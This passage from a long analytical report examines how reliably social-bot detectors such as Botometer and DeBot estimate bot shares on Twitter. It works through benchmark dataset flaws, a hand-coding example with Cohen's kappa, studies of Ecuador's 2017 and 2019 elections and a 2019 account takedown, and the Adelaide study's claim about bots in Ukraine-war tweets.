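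The other three samples contain only flagged accounts, so they can be used to estimate the detector's precision but not how many bots it missed. Even the precision estimate from the sample of 109 is somewhat uncertain. If 2.7 per cent of the flagged accounts were bots, a sample of that size would still contain none about one time in twenty, so up to about 7,300 of the 270,572 flagged followers could have been bots.

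Gallwitz and Kreil go further and say their best guess is that no social bots followed the German parties. They inspected no unflagged followers, and assume that bots were no more common among them than among flagged followers. That assumption is reasonable, but it still allows for up to 14,000 bots among all 521,991 followers. Their sample also doesn't show who ran the accounts that Keller and Klinger flagged in 2017. Botometer's scoring changed in 2018, so a threshold of 0.76 probably picked out different accounts by 2019.

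The judges weren't neutral, either. They knew that Botometer had flagged every account they looked at, and they had already argued in a 2019 opinion piece, *The Social Bot Fairy Tale*, that there was no evidence that social bots exist. They did publish a list of the accounts with a comment on each, so that others could check their judgements.

### The developers' reply

Cresci and colleagues object mainly to how Gallwitz and Kreil label accounts. They say Gallwitz and Kreil counted accounts that automatically post news headlines or cross-post through other apps as human, and treated suspended accounts differently from one analysis to the next. Botometer's definition of a bot includes partly automated accounts, so judging it by a narrower definition makes it look worse than it is.

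The objection is fair, but it makes little difference to the results for the two samples. Among the 109 party followers, the paper describes eight who had posted through Instagram, Facebook or a mobile game. Counting all eight as bots would raise Botometer's precision from zero to about 7 per cent. Someone who lets a game post their high scores also isn't what readers imagine when a newspaper reports that bots are following a political party.

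Cresci and colleagues are more convincing when they reject the conclusion that the whole field is "fundamentally flawed", because Gallwitz and Kreil examined only one detector and didn't test programs such as DeBot that look for synchronised groups. In their tutorial, Yang and colleagues complain, without naming anyone, that some critics pick small sets of accounts with high error rates to argue that no detector is valid or that social bots don't exist. They also call hand-checking "extremely valuable" and ask critics to share their labelled accounts so that developers can improve the tools.

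### Why good test results don't carry over to new discussions

Botometer isn't the only detector with this problem. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, examined the labelled datasets that researchers use to train and test many detectors. For each dataset, they built a decision tree that asks at most four yes-or-no questions about an account, and compared its performance with the best published result. They then tested a larger model on each dataset after training it on all the others. For that second test, the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity and would be 50 per cent for guessing.

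| Dataset | Questions | Accuracy of simple rule | Best reported accuracy | Balanced accuracy when left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | 100% | 84% |
| caverlee-2011 | 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| gilani-2017 | 3 | 77% | 86% | 52% |
| rtbust-2019 | 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

In cresci-2017, asking whether an account has tweeted the word "earthquake" almost separates bots from people. The people in this dataset came from an earlier project on natural disasters, in which an automated account replied to users who mentioned an earthquake and asked them for details. In twibot-2020, the single question is whether Twitter had verified the account. The creators of that dataset started from well-known users and automatically labelled verified accounts as human. In caverlee-2011, the account's creation date is an important clue, probably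 because the researchers caught spammers over about eight months and most of them had only just joined.

If bots were this easy to recognise, a rule learned from one dataset would work on the others. But checking whether an account has mentioned an earthquake, for example, won't identify bots in an election discussion. Simple rules work within a dataset while models fail outside it, which suggests that the detectors have partly learned how researchers collected each set of accounts. The high score for cresci-2017 in the last column fits this explanation, because that dataset shares accounts with another that remained in the training data.

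Hays and colleagues also considered whether the datasets contain different types of bots. They took seven sets of spam bots and trained a small decision tree to tell which set each bot came from. Its balanced accuracy was 75 per cent, compared with less than 15 per cent for guessing. In one set, many of the bots tweeted in Italian. If each set were a fair sample of spam bots in general, the sets would be much harder to tell apart.

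The test on left-out datasets probably makes detectors look somewhat worse than they are. To compare all the datasets, Hays and colleagues used only four numbers for each account: its followers, the accounts it follows, its tweets, and the lists it appears on. Botometer uses over 1,000, but its developers also found that their own models did worse on unfamiliar datasets. In *Social Bots*, Yang and colleagues report that some models even ranked the people in an unfamiliar dataset as more bot-like than the bots. The accuracy of a classifier built for Chile's 2017 presidential election also fell, from over 80 per cent in training to under 60 per cent in testing.

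Cresci and colleagues call the comparison with simple rules unfair, because a rule fitted to one dataset has an advantage over a general-purpose detector. However, Hays and colleagues compared their rules with the best reported result for each dataset, which often came from a model trained on that same dataset. Cresci and colleagues also object to rules that exploit traces of how the data were collected, such as verification. Hays and colleagues acknowledge that these rules would be useless as detectors, and use them only to expose the traces.

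A more substantial reply is that nobody could build the representative dataset the criticism seems to call for. Operators create bots in groups whose members resemble one another, so any collection of known bots will have peculiarities. Researchers can't draw a random sample of all bots, because they don't know how many undiscovered groups exist. Cresci and colleagues add that specialists had warned about these weaknesses for years, and that bot detection is far from solved. The two sides therefore agree on the point that matters for estimating a bot share, which is that a detector's accuracy on standard datasets is weak evidence of its accuracy in a new discussion.

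### Comparing detectors, and tests since 2025

Some researchers run several detectors and look for agreement. Martini and colleagues compared three methods on 122,884 accounts from political discussions in five Western democracies. They used Botometer, another classifier called Tweetbotornot, and a rule that flags very active accounts. All three methods found bots in every discussion, but their results differed greatly, as Hays and colleagues also note. Martini and colleagues doubt that combining methods solves the problem. Agreement is weak evidence if the detectors were trained on the same accounts or rely on the same signs, and when detectors disagree, researchers still can't tell which one is right.

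Newer detectors still depend heavily on old data. *CSC* (2026) presents a September 2026 detector whose main tests include TwiBot-20 and TwiBot-22. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) describes a detector designed to work on unfamiliar accounts. It uses 15 datasets, 14 of them from 2020 or earlier. The other covers the fox8 network, whose bots used language models.

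According to *A Comparative Analysis of Transformer Models in Social Bot Detection* (2025), TwiBot-22's creators generated its labels by combining eight hand-written rules with the output of seven existing classifiers. A new detector can therefore score well on TwiBot-22 partly by reproducing the older classifiers' judgements, including their mistakes.

La Gatta et al. (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*. They trained detectors on three standard datasets and then applied them to a new campaign by bots that adapt their behaviour. Human judges did the same task without feedback. La Gatta et al. also asked language models whether an account was a bot. On TwiBot-20, a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, was right 51 per cent of the time, and 46 per cent after seeing four examples. Calling every account a bot would have been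 more accurate, since 56 per cent of the labelled accounts in that dataset are bots.

### How to check a sample by hand

Because test results carry over so poorly, the developers say in *Social Bots* that the best solution for unfamiliar accounts is to label some from the discussion under study. Before looking at any accounts, researchers should write down what counts as a bot and how to treat awkward cases, such as a newspaper's automatic feed or a person who cross-posts from Instagram. Cresci and colleagues recommend defining bots by automation, which is easier to judge consistently than intent, and publishing the full labeling instructions. If the detector uses a different definition, the check measures how well the detector finds bots as the study defines them.

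The researchers then draw two random samples, one from the flagged accounts and one from the rest. If the discussion has several languages or topics, they should sample each separately, as Rauchfleisch and Kaiser advise, because error rates may differ. They should save the profiles and tweets at the time of collection so that accounts suspended later don't drop out. They combine the two samples into one list in random order, without the bot scores. At least two coders then independently mark each account as a bot, a person or undecided.

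Suppose a detector flags 1,350 of a study's 10,000 accounts as bots. Two coders each check the same 300 flagged accounts and 600 unflagged ones. Both label 84 accounts as bots and 792 as people. They disagree about the other 24, with each coder labelling 12 of those as bots. They agree on 97 per cent of the accounts, but this is less impressive than it seems, because two coders who labelled nearly every account as a person would also agree most of the time.

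Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Each coder called 96 of the 900 accounts bots, or 10.7 per cent. Two coders who labelled accounts at random in those proportions would agree 80.9 per cent of the time. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.973 − 0.809) / (1 − 0.809) = 0.86

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser recommend a similar measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for comparing the coders with the detector. After the coders have discussed the 24 disputed accounts and settled on 12 bots among them, the results might look like this:

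| | All accounts | Checked | Bots among those checked | Estimated bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 405 |
| Not flagged | 8,650 | 600 | 6 (1%) | 87 |
| Total | 10,000 | 900 | 96 | 492 |

The estimated bot share is 4.9 per cent. The detector flagged 405 of the estimated 492 bots, so its sensitivity is 82 per cent. It left 8,563 of the estimated 9,508 people unflagged, so its specificity is 90 per cent. If the researchers later score more accounts from the same discussion, they can use this sensitivity and specificity in the correction formula.

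Estimating the detector's sensitivity requires scaling each sample up to the group it came from. The coders checked more than a fifth of the flagged accounts but only about a fourteenth of the others, so bots that the detector missed are underrepresented in the sample. The detector flagged 90 of the 96 bots that the coders found, but that unscaled rate of 94 per cent overstates its sensitivity.

Most of the uncertainty about sensitivity comes from finding only six bots among the unflagged accounts checked. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.4 to 2.2 per cent, which means between about 30 and 190 missed bots. Sensitivity could therefore be as low as 68 per cent or as high as 93. The only way to narrow that range is to check more unflagged accounts, which is tedious because nearly all of them belong to people.

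Undecided accounts can matter even more. Suppose the coders couldn't decide about 30 of the 600 unflagged accounts and counted them as people. If all 30 were bots, the bot share would be 9.2 per cent instead of 4.9. Researchers should report the share both ways.

### Why human coders are an uncertain standard

The coders see only what an account makes public, so they can't see who or what operates it. For *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, the source of the estimate that 9 to 15 per cent of accounts are bots, four volunteers helped to label 3,000 accounts. The paper says that no simple set of rules can determine whether an account is a bot, and that the labels reflect each annotator's opinion. The researchers left out the accounts that annotators couldn't decide on. That can make a detector look more accurate, because a program may well misclassify the same accounts that puzzle people.

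Coders can agree closely and still be wrong about which accounts are bots. For *Towards Automatic Bot Detection in Twitter for Health-related Tasks* (2019), two professional annotators labelled 10,417 accounts from a database about pregnancy. Their kappa was 0.93 on the 1,000 accounts that both had labelled. But they counted an account as a bot if it didn't appear to post personal information, so a clinic's account would count too, even if a receptionist wrote every tweet.

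Coders can also share a bias. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to think an account is a bot if they disagree with the opinions it posts. Two coders with the same politics could therefore agree and both be wrong, so a study of an election should use coders with different views. Gallwitz and Kreil add that years of news about bots have led coders to expect too many of them.

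When bots are rare, even small errors by coders can distort the result. If coders mistake 2 per cent of people for bots, they will label about 12 of 600 unflagged accounts as bots even if all 600 belong to people. That is twice as many as in the example above, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the detector had missed 170 bots.

Human labels have also shaped the detectors themselves. Four undergraduates spent a month labelling accounts for *An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) because an automatic method had proved inaccurate. Botometer was later trained partly on labels from the same research group. If the students and the detector both count a missing profile picture as a sign of a bot, they will agree about an account without one, whether or not it is a bot.

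Researchers can be certain whether an account is a bot only if they run it themselves or have reliable information from its operator. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser cite an experiment in which Grimme and colleagues built their own bots, some fully and some partly automated, and found that Botometer didn't classify them accurately. Such experiments can show that a detector misses certain bots, but not what share of bots it catches in an election, because political operators may build theirs differently.

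## Ecuador's elections of 2017 and 2019

Ecuador elected a president in 2017 and held local elections on 24 March 2019. Research on the two is easy to confuse because the best-known study, *Presidential Elections in Ecuador* by Riofrío, Ruiz and colleagues, covers the 2017 election but was published in April 2019. An early version, *Tracking Elections* (2018), came out eight months before the local elections.

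Nobody appears to have published a bot share for the 2019 elections, in English or Spanish. Researchers who followed that campaign on Twitter looked mainly at what politicians posted. For example, *Electoral Manifestos and Online Campaign Analysis* (2020) compared the tweets of candidates for mayor of Quito, the capital, with their manifestos. *Analysis of automated accounts and their influence on the opinion* (2019) covers social bots in Ecuador's trending topics generally. Gordon Pico's master's thesis on the same subject, *Desarrollo de una herramienta de minería de datos*, used DeBot but dates from June 2018, before the elections.

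### The 2017 election and the DeBot study

Rafael Correa, president since 2007, did not stand in 2017. His party, Alianza PAIS, nominated Lenín Moreno, Correa's vice-president until 2013. Moreno won 39.36 per cent of the vote in the first round on 19 February, just short of the 40 per cent he needed to win outright. In the second round, on 2 April, he beat the centre-right candidate, Guillermo Lasso, by 51.16 to 48.84 per cent.

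Accusations of online manipulation were already common. Puyosa (2017) writes in *Bots políticos en Twitter en la campaña presidencial #Ecuador2017* that automated propaganda appeared in Ecuador in 2012 and became routine from the 2013 election onwards. Journalists reported that agencies hired by the government's communications secretariat were running it. Riofrío and colleagues wanted evidence from Twitter data.

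In November and December 2016, the researchers collected hundreds of trending topics and the words people used most in tweets about politics. They used these to draw up a list of keywords, including the names of parties, scandals and possible candidates, and an expert on politics checked it. They ran DeBot, which flags accounts that act in sync, on tweets containing the keywords from January to the end of April 2017, and added new topics as the campaign went on.

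DeBot flagged 32,672 accounts as bots. The researchers ranked the keywords in the accounts' tweets by frequency, and an expert judged which keywords favoured or opposed each candidate. They concluded that almost 46 per cent of the bots supported Moreno, and that Lasso received nearly as many hostile tweets as friendly ones.

It is unclear whether the 46 per cent is a share of accounts or of tweets, because Riofrío and colleagues describe it as a share of bots but sorted tweets into categories. The figure lies between Moreno's shares of the vote in the two rounds, so a random selection of politically active Ecuadorians might have divided similarly.

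Keywords are also an unreliable way to tell which side an account supports. Puyosa found Lasso's supporters answering accusations against him with the same hashtags that were used to attack him. Sorting by keyword could count their replies as attacks on Lasso.

### Why the study gives no bot share

Riofrío and colleagues don't report how many accounts used their keywords, so nobody can calculate what percentage of them the 32,672 flagged accounts were. It would be 16 per cent if 200,000 accounts had used the keywords, and 3 per cent if a million had.

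The number of Twitter users in Ecuador is not a reliable base for calculating the share of accounts that were flagged. Puyosa gives 1.2 million users, while Riofrío and colleagues cite a 2015 figure of over 2 million, so the flagged accounts would be 2.7 or 1.6 per cent of users. But many users never tweet about politics, and some of the flagged accounts may have been abroad. The count of flagged accounts also covers four months, so it includes accounts that were active for only a few days.

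Nobody checked a sample of the flagged accounts by hand. The expert checked keywords, and the paper illustrates its results with three accounts that promoted the same candidate. At DeBot's reported precision of 94 per cent, about 2,000 of the 32,672 flagged accounts would not be bots, and precision may have been lower during an election. Because DeBot also misses many bots, the true number of bots could be higher or lower than the number flagged.

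Riofrío and colleagues report that the bots were more active during business hours and close to election days. Like the Spanish study, theirs does not compare this with people's activity on the same days. More tweets containing the keywords would also give DeBot more accounts to examine.

The study is still reasonable evidence that bots took part, because it is unlikely that thousands of accounts would post in sync by coincidence.

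### Moreno's new followers

Riofrío and colleagues also recorded who followed more than 100 political accounts. They did this at the start of January 2017, on 18 February (the day before the first round) and at the end of April. The first two snapshots differ most:

| Account holder | Early January | 18 February | Gain | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenín Moreno | 4,462 | 126,791 | 122,329 | 2,742% |
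| Rafael Correa | 2,877,737 | 3,002,662 | 124,925 | 4.3% |
| Cynthia Viteri | 99,669 | 117,634 | 17,965 | 18% |
| Guillermo Lasso | 244,990 | 259,444 | 14,454 | 5.9% |
| Paco Moncayo | 10,352 | 22,988 | 12,636 | 122% |

Moreno's increase of 2,742 per cent is so large mainly because his account, @Lenin, started with so few followers. Correa gained slightly more followers in the same weeks, but his total rose by only 4.3 per cent. Moreno's percentage alone is therefore weak evidence that a seller of fake followers supplied the new ones.

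There are innocent explanations for a gain of 122,000 followers. Moreno was a former vice-president and the governing party's candidate, so many people had more reason to follow him in February than in early January. Journalists and opponents follow candidates too. Correa, who had 2.9 million followers, could also have brought him tens of thousands by mentioning his account.

Riofrío and colleagues were more worried that many of the new followers had joined Twitter during the campaign. They conclude that the campaign had "flooded Twitter with thousands of accounts" created to support candidates. However, their comparison makes recent accounts stand out, because a follower who joined Twitter on 10 February could not have followed Moreno in early January and so always counts as new, while one who joined in 2012 counts only if they had not followed him before. The researchers acknowledge that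 their method accentuates the most recent period, and call for further research.

Their own charts suggest that recently created accounts can't explain most of Moreno's gain. They show that no more than about 12,000 of his new followers were accounts created since October 2016, roughly a tenth of the followers he had gained by 18 February. Correa, who wasn't a candidate, had about five times as many of these recent accounts. Government supporters may have used bots to follow Correa, or people who had just joined Twitter may have followed him because he was the country's best-known politician.

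A comparison with accounts outside politics would help separate these explanations. If a football club or a singer with millions of Ecuadorian followers gained as many recent accounts in the same weeks, the campaign was probably not the cause.

### Ten hashtags that attacked candidates

Puyosa used a different method to study the second round of the same election. Each day between 12 and 30 March 2017, Puyosa looked for the highest-placed hashtag among Ecuador's top 100 trending topics that personally attacked a candidate for president or vice-president. Some days had no new one, so the sample had ten hashtags. Seven attacked Lasso or his running mate, Andrés Páez, including #LassoPrivatizador ("Lasso the privatiser") and #PáezDelincuente ("Páez the criminal"). The other three attacked Moreno's side.

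For each hashtag, Puyosa mapped the accounts that used it and ran an algorithm that divides a network into closely connected groups. Puyosa then judged from profiles and behaviour which accounts were automated. Suspicious signs included an unusually high proportion of retweets, no conversation with other users, and repeated links to the same material. In the network for #LassoPrivatizador, one group consisted of 45 apparently fake profiles that retweeted only government accounts. They were densely connected to one another but to few other accounts.

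Puyosa concludes that automated accounts were the main promoters of all ten hashtags, and that both sides used them. The government side used them more effectively because its bots were well connected to real activists and officials, while Lasso's activists were largely unconnected to the bots that supported him. Many of those bots already existed for other purposes, often for campaigns in other countries. Some of the automated accounts on both sides appeared to be in Argentina or Venezuela.

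Bots look less decisive in the details of the ten cases. Journalists played an important part in spreading four of the hashtags. #LassoEsMacri, which likened Lasso to Argentina's president, Mauricio Macri, began with a report on Ecuador's state television channel. The most successful hashtag against Moreno, #LeninSeAhuevo (roughly, "Lenin chickened out"), also had the most participation by influential real people.

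The study doesn't give an overall bot share. Its labels are also open to doubt, because Puyosa doesn't report a second coder or an error rate, and a committed party member may well retweet all day without talking to anyone. Some of the accounts labelled as automated, such as the party's own @35PAIS, weren't posing as ordinary people. All ten hashtags had already trended, so the study can't show how often bots tried and failed to create a trend.

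Its most useful figures are the numbers of users it took to make a hashtag trend. About 100 users posting within 15 minutes were enough for #PáezDelincuente, and about 200 for #LassoFalsso. Other hashtags had over a thousand. One hundred accounts would be a negligible share of the bots or people in a national discussion, yet they could put a slogan in front of users who followed none of them. But Puyosa thinks politicians and their advisers overestimate Twitter's importance, since its users in Ecuador amounted to only about a tenth of the electorate.

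Both studies found automated support for both sides, and substantial automated support for Moreno. They used different signs of automation, and the 18 days Puyosa studied fall within the four months when DeBot was running. Neither study reports checking whether DeBot had flagged the 45 profiles in the #LassoPrivatizador network, which would have been a simple test of both methods.

### The accounts that Twitter removed in 2019

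On 20 September 2019, Twitter announced that it had removed 1,019 accounts in Ecuador "earlier in the summer". Boing Boing's *Twitter bans more psyops accounts* (2019) reproduces the statement. Twitter tied the network to the PAIS Alliance (Alianza PAIS) and described the accounts as largely fake. It said that they mainly spread content about President Moreno's administration, focusing on freedom of speech, censorship and technology, and that they manipulated hashtags and retweeted heavily.

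Primicias' *#ElGobiernoDeTodos era el hashtag más usado en las cuentas troll suspendidas* describes the data Twitter published on the accounts. Most of the accounts had fewer than ten followers and were created in 2018 or 2019. They mostly retweeted the government, especially its communications secretariat. Their most used hashtag, #ElGobiernoDeTodos ("the government of all"), appeared 14,623 times. Most of the tweets were sent through TweetDeck, a tool that lets one person run several accounts at once.

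A few accounts were different. One belonged to a former candidate for mayor of Quito and had 9,277 followers. Another, with over 20,000, imitated a news outlet.

News organisations disagreed about which side the network supported. Associated Press (2019) reported that the accounts aimed to undermine Moreno, and added that he had fallen out with Correa and that the party had split. Infosecurity Magazine's *Twitter Culls 10,000 More State-Sponsored Accounts* called the network a propaganda operation supporting Moreno. Twitter's statement is ambiguous, but the data clearly show support for Moreno. The accounts retweeted him and his officials, and several of their profiles praised him by name.

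The Associated Press may have assumed that the accounts belonged to Correa's faction, which was criticising Moreno by then. But a year earlier, the press freedom organisation CPJ (2018) had described Alianza PAIS as Moreno's party and formerly Correa's.

### Why the tweet totals differ

Primicias reports 700,241 tweets from the network. Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024), in *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, count 700,240, posted by 787 accounts between 2010 and 2019. The other 232 accounts have no tweets in the data. Both totals include everything the accounts had posted, whether or not it was part of the operation.

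The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, gives a much lower figure of 310,519 tweets by 785 accounts in *Ecuador*, a page in its database of such operations. The figure is probably lower because ASPI kept only tweets from the 90 days before each account's last tweet, as its *Methodology* explains. Many accounts in Twitter's archives had posted spam or advertisements earlier, probably before somebody bought or repurposed them for politics, and ASPI found that the last 90 days contained the highest proportion of relevant tweets.

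The share of retweets fits this explanation, at 82.5 per cent of Seckin and colleagues' total but 92 per cent of ASPI's. If ASPI's tweets are a subset of the full archive, retweets were about 75 per cent of the tweets ASPI left out. The accounts seem to have posted more of their own tweets before they began amplifying the government. ASPI's total is therefore the better guide to the political operation, and Seckin and colleagues' larger total is the better guide to the accounts' whole history, though neither is limited to an election.

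### Why the takedown is not a bot count

Twitter said that the accounts were fake, which doesn't mean they were automated. TweetDeck makes it easy for a person to post from many accounts by hand. According to ASPI, the network was busier on working days, and 76 per cent of its tweets went out between 8 am and 6 pm. This pattern looks like people working in an office, although somebody could also have scheduled tweets for those hours.

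The accounts also did not tweet at an inhuman rate. ASPI's total averages about 396 tweets per active account, or four to five a day if each was active for all 90 days. The Oxford project's threshold of 50 tweets a day would have missed the average account.

There is better evidence of coordination. In *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media*, Pote, Flammini and Menczer (2026) looked at which applications the accounts in Twitter's archives had used to post. After excluding the most widely used applications, they found 260 Ecuadorian accounts with identical patterns of use, centred on a management tool called MoreSocial.net. The accounts mixed political tweets with tweets about Real Madrid and special offers, which Pote and colleagues interpret as an attempt to look like ordinary people.

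Pote and colleagues also compared the daily activity of every pair of accounts. Of the 33,670 pairs, 5,810 had a correlation above 0.8. Correlated daily activity is a weaker sign of automation than DeBot's matches within seconds, because the tweet counts of any employees who tweet from Monday to Friday will rise and fall together. The shared use of an unusual tool is stronger evidence that one organisation controlled the accounts, but it doesn't show how much of the posting was automatic.

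The list is also a poor basis for estimating how common such accounts were. Twitter removed the accounts it had found and could link to the party, and nobody outside the company knows how many it missed. Twitter did not sample Ecuador's political discussion, so there is no total from which to calculate these accounts' share.

Seckin and colleagues' dataset cannot be used to estimate the share of bots in election discussions. It includes 21,138 comparison accounts that used the same hashtags on the same days as the removed accounts. The removed accounts make up 3.6 per cent of all accounts in the dataset and wrote 48 per cent of the posts. The share of posts is meaningless because the dataset has the removed accounts' entire history but at most 100 posts from each comparison account. The share of accounts is not a reliable bot share either, because the comparison accounts may include bots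 that Twitter never caught, and the hashtags cover nine years and many subjects besides elections.

Some of the tweets do concern local politics. One of the hashtags that Pote and colleagues found, #RodasElPeorAlcalde ("Rodas, the worst mayor"), attacked Mauricio Rodas, who was mayor of Quito until 2019. Researchers could search the archive for the names of the 2019 candidates and count the network's tweets about them. This count would measure the network's activity in the local elections, but not what share of the discussion came from bots.

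The evidence on reach is mixed. The network's most retweeted message got 432 retweets from its accounts, and Puyosa's figures suggest that so many accounts posting one hashtag at the same time could make it trend. But three of the links the accounts shared most were to government videos on YouTube, and ASPI found that none of those videos had passed 300 views by June 2021.

### Did machine learning decide the mayor's race in Quito?

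*The use of social media and AI to shape democracy in Ecuador* (2019), published in Global Information Society Watch, an annual collection of reports on technology and society, makes a much stronger claim about the 2019 elections. It argues that Jorge Yunda's election as mayor of Quito is a clear sign that data mining and machine learning "can determine the outcome of an election". The argument is about using personal data to target particular groups of voters, not about bots, but people could easily cite it as evidence that online manipulation decided the vote.

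GISWatch bases the claim mainly on the result:

| Candidate | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jorge Yunda | 296,096 | 21.39% |
| Luisa Maldonado | 255,007 | 18.42% |
| Paco Moncayo | 246,142 | 17.78% |
| César Montúfar | 234,442 | 16.93% |

It adds that neighbourhoods voted along economic lines, that voting is compulsory for most adults, and that campaigns could buy or download tools for analysing social media. It also charts the political Facebook pages that grew fastest in one week of March.

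None of this is evidence that Yunda's campaign used machine learning. GISWatch doesn't identify a model, a contractor, a dataset or a targeted message. One of the tools it mentions is TweetDeck, which is for managing accounts and reading tweets. GISWatch also says that such tools were easy for amateur advisers to use. If so, Yunda's rivals could have used them too, and the tools alone can't explain his win.

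A simpler explanation for the low winning share is that eighteen candidates split the vote in a single round, which the candidate with the most votes won. If the vote had been split almost evenly, a candidate could have won with slightly more than 5.6 per cent. The top four took 74.5 per cent. GISWatch mentions the fragmented electorate as an opportunity for targeting, but fragmentation alone can produce a result like this.

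Compulsory voting doesn't strengthen the argument. It helps a campaign predict how many people will vote, but not whom they will choose. It also limits one way targeting might work, since a campaign gains less from persuading its supporters to turn out when nearly everybody has to vote. Districts often vote along economic lines even where no one has used machine learning.

Yunda beat Maldonado by 41,089 votes, or 3 percentage points, so a fairly small effect could have changed the winner. But many other things could equally have decided such a close race, such as a popular promise or a rival's mistake. Supporting GISWatch's claim would require records of whom the campaign targeted and a comparison with similar voters it didn't reach.

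### Later elections

Research on later elections has not filled the gap. Work on the 2021 presidential election combined bot detection with software that classifies tweets by sentiment to chart the political leaning of the discussion.

Before the local elections of February 2023, Primicias' *Este es el número de 'trolls' ecuatorianos activados en la campaña* reported a count by Alexis Olivo, a developer who had been tracking Ecuadorian troll accounts since May 2022. Olivo estimated that about 5,900 were active and that at least 70 of them, or 1.2 per cent, were campaigning for a candidate for mayor or provincial prefect. The article doesn't give the size of the election discussion, so the trolls' share of it can't be calculated from these figures.

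Primicias uses "botnets" and "troll accounts" interchangeably. But according to Ecuador Times's English summary of the article, Olivo said that malicious bots had not been detected during campaigns in Ecuador, partly because creating them requires specialised code. That contradicts both studies of the 2017 election, unless Olivo was using a narrower definition of a bot.

Other Ecuadorian researchers surveyed voters and held long interviews with them. They found that social media tended to reinforce people's negative views of candidates but did not change whom they preferred. This evidence is limited because people may not notice what has influenced them.

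## The study behind the claim that 60 to 80 per cent of war tweets came from bots

In 2022, the University of Adelaide announced in a press release, *Bots manipulate public opinion in Russia-Ukraine conflict*, that 60 to 80 per cent of the tweets in a large collection about Russia's invasion of Ukraine had come from bots. Joshua Watt, a mathematics research student, gave that range in the release, which was about a paper he had written with four colleagues. News sites soon reported a covert campaign against Russia.

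In *#IStandWithPutin versus #IStandWithUkraine* (2022), Smart, Watt and colleagues labelled 54 per cent of the accounts they examined as bots, using a rule that probably mislabels many people as bots. The 60 to 80 per cent figure does not appear in the paper's main text.

### Twelve hashtags and half a million accounts

The researchers collected every tweet, retweet, quote tweet and reply that contained any of 12 hashtags from 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion, to 8 March. The hashtags were six slogans, each with and without an initial "I":

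| Supporting Ukraine | Supporting Russia |
|---|---|
| #(I)StandWithUkraine | #(I)StandWithPutin |
| #(I)StandWithZelenskyy | #(I)StandWithRussia |
| #(I)SupportUkraine | #(I)SupportRussia |

The search returned 5,203,746 tweets. Watt and Smart (2022) explain on the data's download page, *Tweets discussing the Russia/Ukraine War*, that the search used the most popular hashtags that clearly belonged to one side. Like other collections based on slogans, this one leaves out people who discussed the war without declaring support for anyone.

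About 1.8 million of the accounts had posted at least one tweet in English. Scoring them all with one access key would have taken six weeks at Botometer's limit of 43,200 accounts a day. The researchers scored a random 26.5 per cent of them, or 483,100 accounts.

The random sample is one of the study's strengths, because an account that tweeted once had the same chance of selection as one that tweeted a thousand times. Bessi and Ferrara had scored only the busiest accounts in the 2016 US election discussion. The sample is also so large that the margin of error from sampling is only about 0.14 percentage points.

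The restriction to English matters more. About two-thirds of the tweets were in English and fewer than 2 per cent in Russian and Ukrainian, according to Declassified Australia (2022), a news site that covered the study. The results therefore apply to a mostly international audience and can't be used to estimate how many bots took part in Ukrainian- or Russian-language discussions of the war.

### The highest of six scores

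Smart and colleagues took the highest of the six scores that the 2020 version of Botometer gives each account, one for each type of bot, and counted the account as a bot if that score was above 0.43. This gave them 256,243 bots and 218,382 accounts that were not bots:

256,243 / (256,243 + 218,382) = 54.0%

The two groups add up to 474,625 accounts, 8,475 fewer than Watt and Smart say they scored. The gap is too small to matter, because the share of bots would be 55 per cent if all the missing accounts were bots and 53 per cent if none were.

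The threshold of 0.43 is a bigger problem. Pew chose it for an older version of Botometer that gave each account a single overall score, so there is no reason to expect it to suit the highest of six scores. Smart and colleagues attribute the number to a paper by Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues, who designed the 2020 version, but it doesn't appear in that paper.

Taking the highest of the six scores gives each person six chances to be mistaken for a bot. If each score wrongly flags 5 per cent of people and the errors are independent, the probability that all six of a person's scores fall below the threshold is 0.95⁶, or about 0.74. The rule would therefore wrongly flag about 26 per cent of people, about five times as many as any one score.

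This is only an illustration, because the real scores are correlated. The six classifiers use the same kinds of information about an account and were trained on overlapping sets of people, so if one mislabels a person as a spammer, another may well mislabel the same person as a fake follower. If all six made the same mistakes, the rule would flag only 5 per cent of people. The real figure for such classifiers would probably be between 5 and 26 per cent.

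The Adelaide rule also lacks a safeguard that Botometer has, a general classifier that can override the other six. If that classifier gives an account a score of 0.2 and the highest of the other six scores is 0.45, Botometer reports 0.2, but the Adelaide rule counts the account as a bot.

The study gives no error rate for the rule, so nobody can correct the 54 per cent with any confidence. The correction formula does show how much depends on that rate. The table below assumes that the rule catches 95 per cent of real bots and that the six scores make independent mistakes:

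| People wrongly flagged by each score | People wrongly flagged by the highest of six | True share that would produce 54% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26% | 40% |
| 10% | 47% | 15% |
| 12% | 54% | 1% |

When the scores are correlated, each one would have to be wrong more often to produce the same result. But Gallwitz and Kreil's tests on accounts known to belong to people make error rates above 10 per cent plausible, although those tests used an older version of Botometer and a different threshold.

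A threshold of 0.43 is also low because Botometer's developers trained each of the six classifiers on equal numbers of people and bots of one type. Suppose, generously, that a score of 0.43 meant a 43 per cent chance of being a bot when half of all accounts are bots. The odds would then be 0.43 to 0.57, or about 0.75. In a discussion where only 15 per cent of accounts are bots, Bayes' rule (which Yang and colleagues use to calculate Botometer's complete automation probability, or CAP) multiplies those odds by 0.15/0.85. The result is odds of about 0.13, or a 12 per cent chance of being a bot, so about seven in eight accounts just above the threshold would belong to people.

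Smart and colleagues also report an average CAP of 0.42 for one side's accounts and 0.43 for the other's. An average CAP is not a bot share, and misreading it as one would give 42 or 43 per cent, compared with 54 per cent from the same data under the highest-of-six rule.

### Looking for the source of 60 to 80 per cent

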